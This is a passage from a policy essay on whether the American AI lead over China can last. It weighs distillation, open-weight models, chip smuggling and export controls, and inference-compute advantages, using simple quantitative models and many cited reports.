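Even if all the premises are true, they show only that the lead has a limit. Epoch AI lists three ways for a developer with little compute to keep up: invent better methods faster than the leader, reproduce the leader's methods, or train on the leader's outputs. Only the first gives it a real chance of overtaking the leader, though catching up makes it easier to overtake later. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of agreements to restrain AI, models a follower that starts six months behind and advances through both its own research and knowledge that spreads from the leader. If this follower gets ahead, it likewise has to rely on its own research.

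A simpler model, with invented numbers, shows what sets the limit. Let the leader's capability grow at a rate $g$ and let the follower's own research add $h$. By learning from the leader, the follower also closes a fraction $k$ of the remaining gap $D$ each month. Then

$$\frac{dD}{dt}=g-h-kD.$$

If $g$ is larger than $h$, the gap settles at $(g-h)/k$. Dividing this by $g$, the leader's speed, gives the lead in months:

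$$T=\frac{1}{k}\left(1-\frac{h}{g}\right).$$

Suppose the follower would progress at half the leader's speed on its own, and leakage lets it close 10% of the gap each month. The lead then settles at five months. If the leader doubles its speed and the follower's own research continues at the same pace, the lead grows to seven and a half months. However fast the leader moves, the lead cannot exceed ten months, which is Gastfriend's point about the boat.

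At the faster pace, however, the gap in ability has tripled. So a lead that is capped in months can still become a much larger military or scientific advantage if AI development accelerates. In this model, the lead disappears only if the follower's own research becomes as fast as the leader's ($h$ catches up with $g$).

Below its headline, the Axios article allowed that American companies might pull ahead again and said the lasting problem was China's ability to close the gap quickly. That describes a capped lead. A cap of five months would leave some room for Plan C but rule out the 12-to-24-month lead in Anthropic's first scenario. To show that the lead will vanish altogether, critics need a reason for the leader to slow down or for the follower's own research to speed up, and they have offered both.

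### What open weights add

Moonshot gave away K3's weights. When a Chinese company releases a model's weights, others can build on the model without an Anthropic or OpenAI account. The weights are also more useful to them than a collection of answers because they can train the weights directly. Blocking most Chinese developers is therefore not enough, because one that gets through can supply the rest. The benefits also reach other countries. Graylin and Rosenwasser mention in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (2026) that Singapore's national model and one from Rio de Janeiro's city government both build on Alibaba's Qwen.

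Free models also threaten the leaders' income. In Interconnects' *Kimi K3*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that strong open-weight models sharply reduce the profit margins of companies that keep their weights closed. Those companies then have less to reinvest in the next model, and investors expect less from them and put in less money. This lowers $g$ in the equation above. Lambert agrees with Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist".

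This is the most convincing explanation of how leakage could shrink the lead rather than just cap it, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Lambert himself expects OpenAI and Anthropic to remain among the most valuable companies in the world. He also welcomes some slowing, since it gives people more time to deal with new capabilities. Bruegel, a think tank in Brussels, says governments can either tolerate free-riding for the sake of competition and innovation, or suppress it and protect the profits that pay for new models.

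### Whether restrictions speed up the rivals

Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the chip controls have backfired, because China narrowed the gap during three years of tightening restrictions. They suggest that the controls may have caused this by forcing China to build a cheaper and more self-sufficient AI industry, whose models it then gave away. They also point out that when Washington allowed limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged Chinese developers from buying it so that demand would go to domestic chipmakers, even though the available Chinese chips were worse.

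A shortage of compute could explain the gain in efficiency, because it gives a developer good reason to try risky methods that save compute. A developer whose training runs cost many times more may prefer methods it knows will work. Moonshot reported that changes to K3's design and training made it about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor, K2, at turning compute into capability.

Still, the gap might have narrowed even more without the controls, as their supporters argue. Chinese engineers with plentiful chips could also have looked for efficient methods, and would have had more compute to test them. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Google, which have plenty of compute, developed many of the most important innovations, including reasoning models. The H200 episode suggests that Beijing will accept weaker models now in return for independence later. That supports the claim that controls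 strengthen China in the long run, but it also means that China progresses more slowly in the meantime.

Elly Rostoum, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis, says the strategy of restricting China "has shown its limits". But she also thinks restrictions on chip sales give American companies a few years, and that whoever has the most compute will probably win. A few years would be enough for most strategies that depend on a lead. She mainly objects to treating restriction as a permanent solution.

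A similar argument applies to distillation. Lambert passes on a suggestion from Kevin Xu of Interconnected Capital that companies addicted to distillation will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead. Cutting them off would lengthen the American lead for a while, but might make them stronger competitors later. According to AsiaOne, the Shanghai Jiao Tong University researchers who trained a model on o1's answers also warned that relying too much on distillation could stifle original work and leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. If so, leakage raises $k$ but holds down $h$, which helps Chinese developers stay close behind but not overtake. Nobody has cut them off completely, so Xu's prediction remains untested.

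### The Chinese response

Chinese officials still say, as they did in Chengdu, that distillation is standard practice. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report that the Commerce Ministry gave the same answer to the three American agencies on 9 September and added that their allegations had no legal basis. The ministry said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the allegations as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. People's Daily's *Politicizing a technical issue exposes U.S. hegemonic logic* (2026), a commentary in the Communist Party's newspaper, repeated the charges that the United States applies double standards and is trying to monopolise computing power.

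The ministry has a point about the law. LawAI rules out copyright, partly because an AI system can't be an author, and considers patents a poor fit. Toner thinks trade-secret law might apply where a company uses distillation to recreate a competitor's training data. But defending distillation doesn't excuse using fraudulent accounts to get around a seller's restrictions. Fedasiuk wants Washington to punish the fraud but not distillation itself.

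Fudan University's *America's “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) asks why only Chinese companies face accusations of theft when Stanford's Alpaca and Berkeley's Vicuna also learned from the outputs of OpenAI's models. The Fudan analysts note that Anthropic itself agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books. They accept that distillation can bring a model close to its teacher on specific tasks, but deny that it can replace advances such as DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention, a change to the model's architecture. They also argue that cheap copying turns huge American investments into a disadvantage by lowering the return on them. So they treat copying as cheap enough to hurt American investors but too limited to explain Chinese success, which is consistent if some abilities are much easier to copy than others.

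If the Fudan analysts are right about Chinese innovation, though, the American lead is less secure than the argument from leakage implies. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capabilities into a home-grown part and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation and smuggled chips. American companies can try to stop distillation, but better API security does nothing about the home-grown part. The American officials who blame distillation for most of China's progress are therefore, in effect, optimistic that the lead can be restored.

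### Borrowing in both directions

American developers build on Chinese models too (Hsiao 2026, *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*). In March 2026 the American coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. Developers found the name of a Kimi model in its API responses, and a Cursor co-founder admitted that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Cursor later said that only about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 had gone into that base model. According to Interconnects, Nvidia's recent Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models. American companies also borrow from each other. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology.

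Using published weights is different from buying answers through fake accounts, and it does less to preserve the Western lead than the number of borrowers might suggest. Cursor and Nvidia gain from Chinese models because their own are weaker in some respects. The developer of the world's best model has less to learn from a weaker model's answers than from published methods. Epoch AI points out that companies with plenty of compute can copy ideas from companies with little, especially those that release their models openly. If a method helps both sides equally, it leaves a tenfold difference in compute unchanged.

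## How supporters of chip export controls answer the distillation objection

If a Chinese company can train on answers from Claude, the number of advanced chips it can import may seem to matter less. Anthropic and others who want to preserve the American lead mainly by restricting chips have faced some form of this objection since DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

### Amodei's first answer

R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, and DeepSeek had reported a training cost of under $6 million for V3, the model R1 was built on. Many people took this to mean that the chip controls had failed. About a week later, Amodei argued in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that the controls now mattered more. He was addressing the broader objection that Chinese companies can make good models so cheaply that restricting chips is pointless, and he took no position on whether DeepSeek had distilled American models.

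Amodei thought V3's low training cost was about what one should expect. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling by a factor of four each year. DeepSeek trained V3 up to a year after the American models that people compared it with, and he judged it about a factor of two worse, so V3 would have been on trend at an eighth of their cost. He also didn't expect cheaper training to reduce the demand for chips, because when a new method halves the cost of a model, companies spend at least as much as before and train a better one.

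Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to require millions of chips. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000, worth around $1 billion, and he didn't think the controls were designed to stop a purchase of that size. He argued that smugglers could hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion, let alone $100 billion. He also thought R1 had appeared at an unusual moment. Companies had only just begun to scale up reinforcement learning for reasoning, so an extra million dollars still bought a large improvement and several companies could keep up. He expected this period to end quickly as spending grew.

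In an early February 2025 interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk, he called two years the largest lead he could imagine and suggested using six months of it for safety. He worried less about Chinese companies that rented chips in foreign data centres than about those that owned them, because a supplier can cut off rented chips at any moment, whereas a company can keep training new models on chips it owns. He still wanted to stop large-scale renting eventually. He treated distillation as a separate problem, for companies to handle with detection and monitoring.

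His forecast for hardware has held up, since the American advantage in chips has grown, but the lead in models hasn't. Amodei wrote in 2025 that V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security policy, put the American lead at six to nine months. These figures are rough, and the earlier one describes a single model, but they don't suggest that the chip shortage was pushing Chinese developers further behind.

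Supporters can reply that a lead of the same number of months now represents a larger gap in capabilities than it used to. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a 2026 memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (a think tank), cites a British government assessment that frontier capabilities now double every four months, down from every eight. The memo also puts leading Chinese open-weight models about eight months behind. On those figures, an eight-month lag used to mean one doubling and now means two. Still, supporters of the controls have mostly tried to explain why the lead isn't longer.

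### Copying also takes chips

When Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distillation in February 2026, it said that extracting capabilities on the scale it alleged requires advanced chips, so export controls limit distillation as well as ordinary training. CNAS likewise argues that the controls limit the compute available to train on distilled answers and to run the resulting models. In its March memo, IAPS accepts that distillation partly gets around the controls but repeats Anthropic's point that it still takes substantial compute.

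How much compute depends on which part of the work one counts. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about

$$C\approx 6ND$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters (weights) that the model uses for each token and $D$ is the number of tokens. Nathan Lambert estimates, in a figure that CNAS quotes, that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report came to between 150 and 400 billion tokens. Suppose a student model uses 40 billion parameters per token and trains once on all 400 billion. That takes about $10^{23}$ operations. If an Nvidia H100 chip manages 400 trillion useful operations a second, a thousand of them would finish in about three days.

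Imitating another model's answers takes little compute, so chip controls can't do much to prevent it. A developer needs much more compute to train a base model good enough to learn from the answers, run reinforcement learning afterwards, and find out which answers help. Copied answers don't always improve a model, so finding a mixture that works may take many trial runs.

The best counterargument, which CNAS also makes, is that buying answers from another developer's model reduces the need for chips of one's own. This is most attractive to developers that are short of chips, so tighter controls increase the incentive to copy even as they limit what the copier can do next. Reuters' November investigation, as published by AsiaOne, describes distillation as part of China's effort to offset the chip curbs.

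### Compute as a source of better methods

Supporters also answer the claim that a shortage of chips makes Chinese engineers more inventive. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress in this way. Anthropic's *2028* paper replies that researchers need compute to discover efficient methods, because they have to test their ideas. If, for example, one idea in 50 works, a company with enough compute for 1,000 tests a month will find about 20 improvements, while a company with enough for 100 will find about two. Each improvement then lets the first company do more with its larger stock of chips. Anthropic expects this effect to strengthen as AI models do more of the research, since additional chips will then act as additional researchers.

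This is plausible, but it assumes that the leader can keep its discoveries to itself. In the simple model from the previous section, a shortage of chips slows the follower's own research but doesn't stop the follower from learning from the leader. If that learning still closes 10% of the gap each month, slowing the follower's own research from half the leader's speed to a quarter raises the lead from five months to seven and a half. Stopping that research would raise the lead only to ten months.

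In this example, the leader therefore can't get the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for unless the follower also learns less from it. If the follower's own research runs at half the leader's speed, the 10% must fall to about 4% for a 12-month lead and about 2% for a 24-month lead. The numbers are invented, but they show why Anthropic asks for action on distillation as well as on chips, since compute alone can't make the lead compound if each discovery soon reaches the follower.

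### Smuggled and rented chips

Anthropic says the lead is short because Chinese companies have had far more American compute than the controls were supposed to allow, as well as American models to copy. On this view, Washington's policy is sound but has gaps.

There is plenty of evidence that chips are smuggled past the controls. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, or roughly a third of the country's AI compute. (Newer chips count as more than one H100.) Epoch added up the diversions that prosecutors and journalists had alleged, adjusting for errors and undetected cases. It also estimated the total from the number of sellers in China's grey market and how much each one sold. The range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because it is unclear how much smuggling goes unnoticed.

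In the largest known case, American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others in March 2026 for allegedly diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers. In September, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* added evidence from trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. On a smaller scale, C4ADS (2026) found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million, bundled into larger contracts.

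In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) put the total diverted to China at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, which is enough power for several hundred thousand chips. Deutscher (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China* that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made the acknowledgment in early December. His admission carries some weight because it doesn't help Nvidia.

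Amodei's forecast about smuggling looks mixed in hindsight. He expected smugglers to obtain tens of thousands of chips but not a million. Epoch AI's central estimate, counted in actual chips, is 466,000 by the end of 2025.

Much of the access was legal, however. Tom's Hardware's *Alibaba and ByteDance allegedly train Qwen and Doubao LLMs using Nvidia chips*, which draws on Financial Times reporting, describes how both companies leased data centres in Southeast Asia from non-Chinese operators, as American rules generally allowed. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the Senate banking committee about another route in June. In *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) explained that the Biden administration had folded its limits on Chinese companies' foreign purchases into a broader rule in January 2025. The Trump administration stopped enforcing that rule in May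 2025 without replacing it. For about a year, a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could apparently buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which its parent could not buy in China. Better policing would not have stopped such purchases, because the rules had a gap.

Feith counts the effort Chinese companies put into smuggling among the "signs of a policy that is biting". The smuggling shows that they want American chips badly and have trouble getting them. But high cigarette taxes also create smugglers, whether or not people smoke less. Whether the controls limit Chinese AI much depends on how many chips they keep out, which smuggling alone doesn't show.

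Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024), in *Whack-a-Chip*, draw the opposite conclusion from the same kind of evasion and call hardware controls futile. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, adds that such controls can't work unless they cover more and more of the digital economy. Washington has been extending them in this way, from chips to foreign subsidiaries and then to data centres. If smugglers and intermediaries will always find another route, it makes little sense to defend the policy by describing how it would work without them.

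But some controls are much easier to enforce than others. Feith's best example is extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique for printing the finest features on advanced chips. The United States and the Netherlands have worked together since 2019 to keep the lithography machines out of China. A single Dutch company makes them, and they are so large that smuggling one would be much harder than hiding a few servers in a shipment.

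If smuggled and rented chips account for part of China's progress, distillation accounts for less of it. Anthropic blames both, but their relative importance affects which remedy would help. Shutting Chinese companies out of the APIs would gain the United States little if they kept up mainly because they had American chips, while catching smugglers would do less than Anthropic hopes if they kept up mainly through distillation.

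### Where China would be without the controls

Anthropic says that without the controls China would have had everything it needed to match or surpass American AI. China already has talented researchers, plenty of energy and data, and a government willing to spend heavily, and the obvious thing it lacks is chips.

Nobody can observe what would have happened if Washington had never restricted chip exports. On a related question, Chhabra said the United States could have been 12 to 18 months ahead if Chinese companies had not distilled its models, but he gave no method. According to CNAS, a good estimate would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the copied data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars, and researchers don't have the data or the starting model. The effect of the chip controls is even harder to isolate because it involves several years of decisions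 by a whole industry. Any estimate would also measure the effect of a fairly loose policy. The House Select Committee on the CCP found that China still lawfully buys large volumes of advanced AI chips and remains the largest market for chipmaking equipment.

Critics doubt that China would be further ahead without the controls, because the controls gave its chipmakers a protected home market. Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* reports that China's self-sufficiency in AI chips rose from below 10% in 2020 to 41% in 2025. Feith replies that China also came to dominate or become self-sufficient in solar panels, batteries, drones, high-speed rail and several other industries where it faced no comparable controls. This is a good answer to the claim that the controls caused the drive for self-sufficiency, but China's success in those industries also suggests that it may succeed in chips.

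Amodei told ChinaTalk that Chinese chipmakers would probably catch up over 10 to 15 years. He considered that almost irrelevant because he expected the critical period for AI to come by 2030. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* also concludes that export controls can slow China's efforts but not stop them. So the case for the controls depends heavily on when very powerful AI arrives. A delay may be all the United States needs if it arrives in 2028, but if it takes until 2038, the controls may have helped to create a competitor by then.

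### What Chinese executives say

Supporters often point out that Chinese companies complain about chips. In January 2026, executives from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu warned that China had a slim chance of catching up and named American export controls as a constraint, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US’ lead is widening* (2026). Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, saw a less than 20% chance that any Chinese company would overtake OpenAI or Anthropic through fundamental breakthroughs within three to five years, according to Business Today's *‘Stretched thin’* (2026). Anthropic also quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of supplying controlled American chips to China "huge, really huge".

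These executives know their own computing budgets better than anyone in Washington, but they also had a reason to stress the shortage. Semafor quotes an analyst who thought they were lobbying Beijing to let them import Nvidia's H200. Chinese chipmakers have the opposite incentive. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that his worries about the controls had eased, according to CSIS. Anthropic suspects Chinese officials of calling the controls futile to influence American policy, and the executives deserve some of the same suspicion. Lin's estimate is about overtaking the Americans, so it is compatible with Chinese companies staying six months behind for years.

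Moonshot made a more useful statement in November. The company usually puts out a major release every six months, and The Business Times reported that it expects releases to take 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If it does lose that compute, outsiders will be able to see whether its releases slow down.

### Who benefits from the controls

American companies also have a stake in this argument. Anthropic's models compete with cheap Chinese ones. In the 2028 scenario it prefers, Chinese AI companies hardly compete for customers outside a small group of autocracies, which would be very good for Anthropic's business. Mueller accuses frontier labs of wanting protection from competition. Analysts at Fudan University point out that Anthropic used its February accusations to stress the need for chip controls, which it already supported.

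Huang, whose company Nvidia wants to sell chips to China, argues that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market and that licensed sales preserve American influence. Amodei says the United States should sell China neither powerful chips nor the equipment to make them. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports both positions. Either man could be right even though his position is also profitable for him. But the companies with the best information about smuggling, accounts and chip sales all have money at stake, so figures that outsiders can check are especially valuable.

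### What result would count against the controls

There is a danger of supporters winning the argument whatever happens. If the lead grows, the controls worked. If it stays small, China must have evaded them. Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028 fit this pattern, since strict controls go with a long lead in one and loose controls go with a short lead in the other. The company doesn't describe the two remaining combinations, and those are the ones that would count against it:

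| | The lead stays at some months | The lead grows past a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies still obtain many restricted chips | Anthropic's forecast if Washington doesn't act | Chip controls don't explain the lead |
| Chinese companies obtain few restricted chips | China can keep up without them | Anthropic's forecast if Washington acts |

Using this table requires measuring access to chips separately from the quality of Chinese models. Otherwise a supporter can take every good Chinese model as proof of chip smuggling. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates and the Malaysian trade records don't depend on model quality, though they are imprecise. The largest missing figure is for rented compute. According to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, cloud providers don't publish how much Chinese customers use.

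Miller (2025), in *US Chip Export Controls and China's AI*, proposes judging the controls by China's ability to make chips, the sophistication of its models and its share of the market for AI infrastructure. The controls can succeed by one measure and fail by another, and so far they have done better at limiting chipmaking than at holding back models.

The November rule on sales to foreign data centres offers a test of how much overseas compute matters. If it matters as much as supporters believe, Moonshot and other Chinese companies should release major models less often during 2027. Slower releases would lengthen the lead even if each new model came as close to the frontier as the last one. Going from a release every six months to one every 12 months raises the average age of a company's newest model from three months to six, which adds three months to the average lead. If Chinese companies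 lose most of their overseas compute but keep to their old schedules, with models as close to the frontier as before, that would be strong evidence against the controls.

A moderate slowdown would be harder to interpret. In *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) reports that chip curbs and the crackdown on distillation could together put Chinese models up to nine months behind. Nine months is only the upper end of the range Chhabra gave in July, and three months short of the point at which Anthropic's better scenario begins.

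The two crackdowns coincide, so an industry-wide slowdown wouldn't show which one caused it, but comparing companies might. ByteDance reportedly trains its flagship models in Southeast Asia and isn't among the six companies that American agencies accused of distillation in September. Anthropic says MiniMax relied heavily on Claude. If ByteDance slows down much more than MiniMax, the loss of chips is the likelier cause. If MiniMax slows down more, the likelier cause is the loss of answers from American models. The comparison is imperfect, since Chhabra says virtually all the leading Chinese labs distil. If a Chinese company trained a frontier-level model entirely on Chinese chips, that would be clearer evidence that the controls no longer hold China back. DeepSeek's V4 isn't such a model, because the company reportedly trained it on Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

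## The case that the lasting lead is in computing power for running models

Supporters of the chip controls have struggled to explain why Chinese models are still only months behind. Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, thought American policymakers were paying too much attention to that gap. In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), he predicted that China would probably match American models that year. The prediction was premature, since Anthropic's Chhabra still claimed a lead of six to nine months in July 2026, but Heim's argument doesn't depend on whether China has caught up.

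Heim compares compute to factory equipment. A manufacturer with few production lines can still make one excellent product, but it can't make many, and each one costs more. Similarly, a Chinese developer can gather enough chips to train one strong model, because even American companies have spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. Much of the rest is inference compute, which runs finished models for users. He suggests thinking of AI systems as "virtual employees", whose number depends on how much compute a country has.

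On this view, a country's AI power is roughly the quality of its models times the number of copies it can run. Leakage mainly affects quality. A Chinese developer can use Claude's answers to train a model to repair software, but it still needs chips to run copies of that model.

Others who expect America to stay ahead also point to compute. In the *AI 2027* scenario, China steals American algorithms and weights but stays three to six months behind through 2028. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* attributes this gap to compute. Feith told senators in June 2026 that compute was likely to be the decisive factor in deploying AI systems as well as training them. Heim's argument is the strongest reply to the leakage objection because it holds even if Chinese models become as good as American ones.

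### Counting copies

The number of copies a country can run, $N$, is its inference compute $C$ divided by the compute $c$ that each copy uses:

$$N=\frac{C}{c}.$$

By a common rule of thumb, a language model needs about two operations per parameter to produce one token. A model that uses 100 billion parameters per token and produces 100 tokens a second therefore needs 20 trillion operations a second. If an Nvidia H100 chip performs 100 trillion useful operations a second on this kind of work, it can run five copies at once, and a million H100s can run five million.

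Most of these details cancel out when one compares two countries. With $L$ for the leader and $F$ for the follower,

$$\frac{N_L}{N_F}=\frac{C_L}{C_F}\times\frac{c_F}{c_L}.$$

If both sides run the same model and the leader has 11 times the inference compute, it can run 11 times as many copies. If the follower then trains a smaller model on the leader's answers, and this model needs a third of the compute to run, the ratio falls to 11/3, or about 3.7. So distillation can reduce the leader's advantage in the number of copies even though the follower gains no chips.

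The smaller model will usually be somewhat worse, and this matters more on longer tasks. Suppose the leader's model gets each step of a job right 99% of the time, the follower's gets it right 98% of the time, and a single mistake ruins the job. On jobs of five steps, the leader succeeds 95% of the time and the follower 90%, so the leader finishes about 3.9 times as many. On jobs of 100 steps, the leader succeeds 37% of the time and the follower 13%, so the leader finishes about ten times as many. At that length, the follower has lost nearly everything it gained by using the smaller model.

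The leader can also distil its own model, and it has the full lists of output probabilities, which API customers don't get. If both sides run models that cost a third as much to run, the ratio returns to 11. The follower keeps its advantage in running costs only where American companies choose to run larger models.

Extra compute can also improve answers. In ChinaTalk's interview *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, Heim explained that reasoning models need more compute because they write more tokens before they answer. He left open whether China would have enough compute to offer such models to large numbers of users. A country with more compute can also run a model on the same problem several times and keep whichever answer passes a check. If one attempt has a 10% chance of success, 11 independent attempts have a 69% chance of at least one success. This works well for code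 and mathematical proofs, where answers are easy to check, and badly for business strategy.

### How much more compute the United States has

The elevenfold figure comes from Anthropic's *2028* paper, which credits it to "one study" without naming it. The figure is a forecast of the lead the United States would have if it tightened its restrictions. Other estimates range from under four times to 49 times, mainly because they count different chips and assume different policies.

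Anthropic also cites an estimate that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, gives those figures for a deliberately generous case in which Huawei makes two million chips in 2026 and four million in 2027. In his median case, Huawei makes half as many chips and produces under 3% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 1% in 2027.

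A newer estimate from Epoch AI, updated in September 2026, falls between McGuire's two cases. It puts 2026 production at 1.5 million chips for Huawei and 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so their combined computing power equals that of 880,000 H100s, just under 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Huawei has been drawing on a stockpile of foreign memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year. With Chinese memory alone, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

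Neither company makes all of its country's chips. Google designs its own, called TPUs, and Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom shipped about two million H100-equivalents of them in the third quarter of 2026. That is more than twice what Huawei is likely to produce all year. In China, Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 accelerators in 2026, according to Chan's April testimony to Congress, *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (2026).

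The gap between the countries is smaller than the gap between Nvidia and Huawei, because China has also acquired a lot of foreign chips. In October, Epoch AI estimated that since 2022 about 72% of the world's AI compute had ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes. That is roughly seven to one. (Heim wrote "roughly 10 times" in 2025, although the chart in his commentary gives the two countries 77% and 12%, which is nearer six and a half.)

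The ratio among new chips depends heavily on which exports Washington allows. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, estimated that with no exports to China and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much of the compute produced in 2026 as China, depending on the number format used to rate the chips. Another IFP analysis put the figure at 31, falling to under four if the United States sold China the B30A, a version of Nvidia's Blackwell chip designed for the Chinese market. President Trump declined to allow those sales. But IFP (2026) calculated in March that the rule on the older H200 could allow China to import up to a million of those chips, with about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make this year.

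The table applies the copies formula to these estimates, assuming that both countries use the same share of their compute for running models.

| Basis of the estimate | US copies per Chinese copy, equal models | If the Chinese model is three times cheaper to run |
|---|---|---|
| Chips made in 2026, no exports or smuggling | 31 | 10.3 |
| Forecast under tighter controls | 11 | 3.7 |
| Chips that ended up in each country since 2022 | 7.2 | 2.4 |
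| Chips made in 2026, if China could buy B30As | under 4 | under 1.3 |

The first and last rows concern new chips, which soon outnumber old ones. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. American companies are also spending far more than Chinese ones. Chan says Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend just over $53 billion across three years.

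All of these estimates measure arithmetic speed, which isn't always what limits a chip running a model. The chip first processes the prompt, which is mostly arithmetic. It then generates the answer one token at a time and must fetch the model's weights from memory again for each token, so memory speed often limits how fast it can generate text. China bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which have weak processors but fast memory, before sales stopped in April 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts them as only 224,000 H100s, but considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for serving users. Counting each H20 as one H100 would raise its estimate of China's total available compute from 2.8 million H100-equivalents to about 4.1 million.

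A better measure might also favour the United States. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its arithmetic capacity grew only 2.6-fold. That suggests newer chips are better at running agents than their arithmetic capacity implies, and China has the most trouble buying the newest chips. I wouldn't put much weight on whether the true ratio is six or nine, but only a very large error would bring it near one.

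### What the extra copies could do

Heim expects the advantage to show up across the economy, in fields such as drug discovery, logistics and robotics. Epoch AI thinks capacity will probably be short, at least for a while, for long agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps and keeps a lot of text in memory. Prices for the best models would then rise, and many everyday users would move to smaller ones. In a shortage, a country with more chips could do more of the useful work. National totals would matter little if models were so cheap to run that everyone had as many copies as they wanted.

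But a country probably runs fewer frontier models than its total computing power suggests. According to Epoch AI, most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading labs, though their share is growing. A country with seven times as many chips therefore won't necessarily run seven times as many copies of the best model.

In automated research, more copies of a model help most when there are many separate ideas to test, and much less when each step depends on the one before. If a tenth of a project has to happen in sequence, no number of copies can make it more than ten times faster, and going from 100 copies to 1,100 shortens it by less than 8%. Experiments also need chips, which leaves fewer for running copies. So 11 times the compute won't produce 11 times the progress, although it might still speed up progress a good deal.

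Under Greenblatt's Plan C, a developer that can run more AI systems also gets more safety work done in each month of lead. An advantage in compute could therefore make up for some of the months lost to leakage, provided that the developer assigns the additional systems to safety.

Cyber defence may be the clearest case for running many copies of a model. An attacker needs only one way into a network, so the defender has to check all the software it relies on. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) suggest in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that large investors in compute could use their better models to find weaknesses before weaker models can exploit them. Even if their models stopped improving, these investors could still defend by running more copies or faster ones. But organisations such as hospitals would still have to install the repairs, and extra copies of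 a model can't make them do it.

### Old capabilities and new ones

Pilz and colleagues also explain how a leader can stay ahead while everyone else gains access to what it used to have. They write a model's performance $p$ as a function of the money $i$ spent on the compute to train it:

$$p=f_t(i).$$

As chips and algorithms improve, the same money buys better performance, so $f_{t+1}(i)>f_t(i)$. One result is the access effect: a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more developers can reach it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The other is the performance effect, in which a developer that keeps spending the same amount gets a better model.

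Amodei guessed in 2025 that the cost of training a model of a given quality falls by a factor of four each year. If he is right, a follower can spend $250 million to match a model that cost the leader $1 billion a year earlier. But the leader, still spending $1 billion, can now train a model that would have cost $4 billion a year earlier. With these budgets, the follower gets every capability a year after the leader.

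This simple version of the model assumes that developers share the efficiency gains equally and can use only what they train themselves. Leakage breaks the second assumption. It strengthens the access effect, because the follower can reach an old capability sooner and for less money, but it doesn't stop the leader from using its larger budget to reach the next one.

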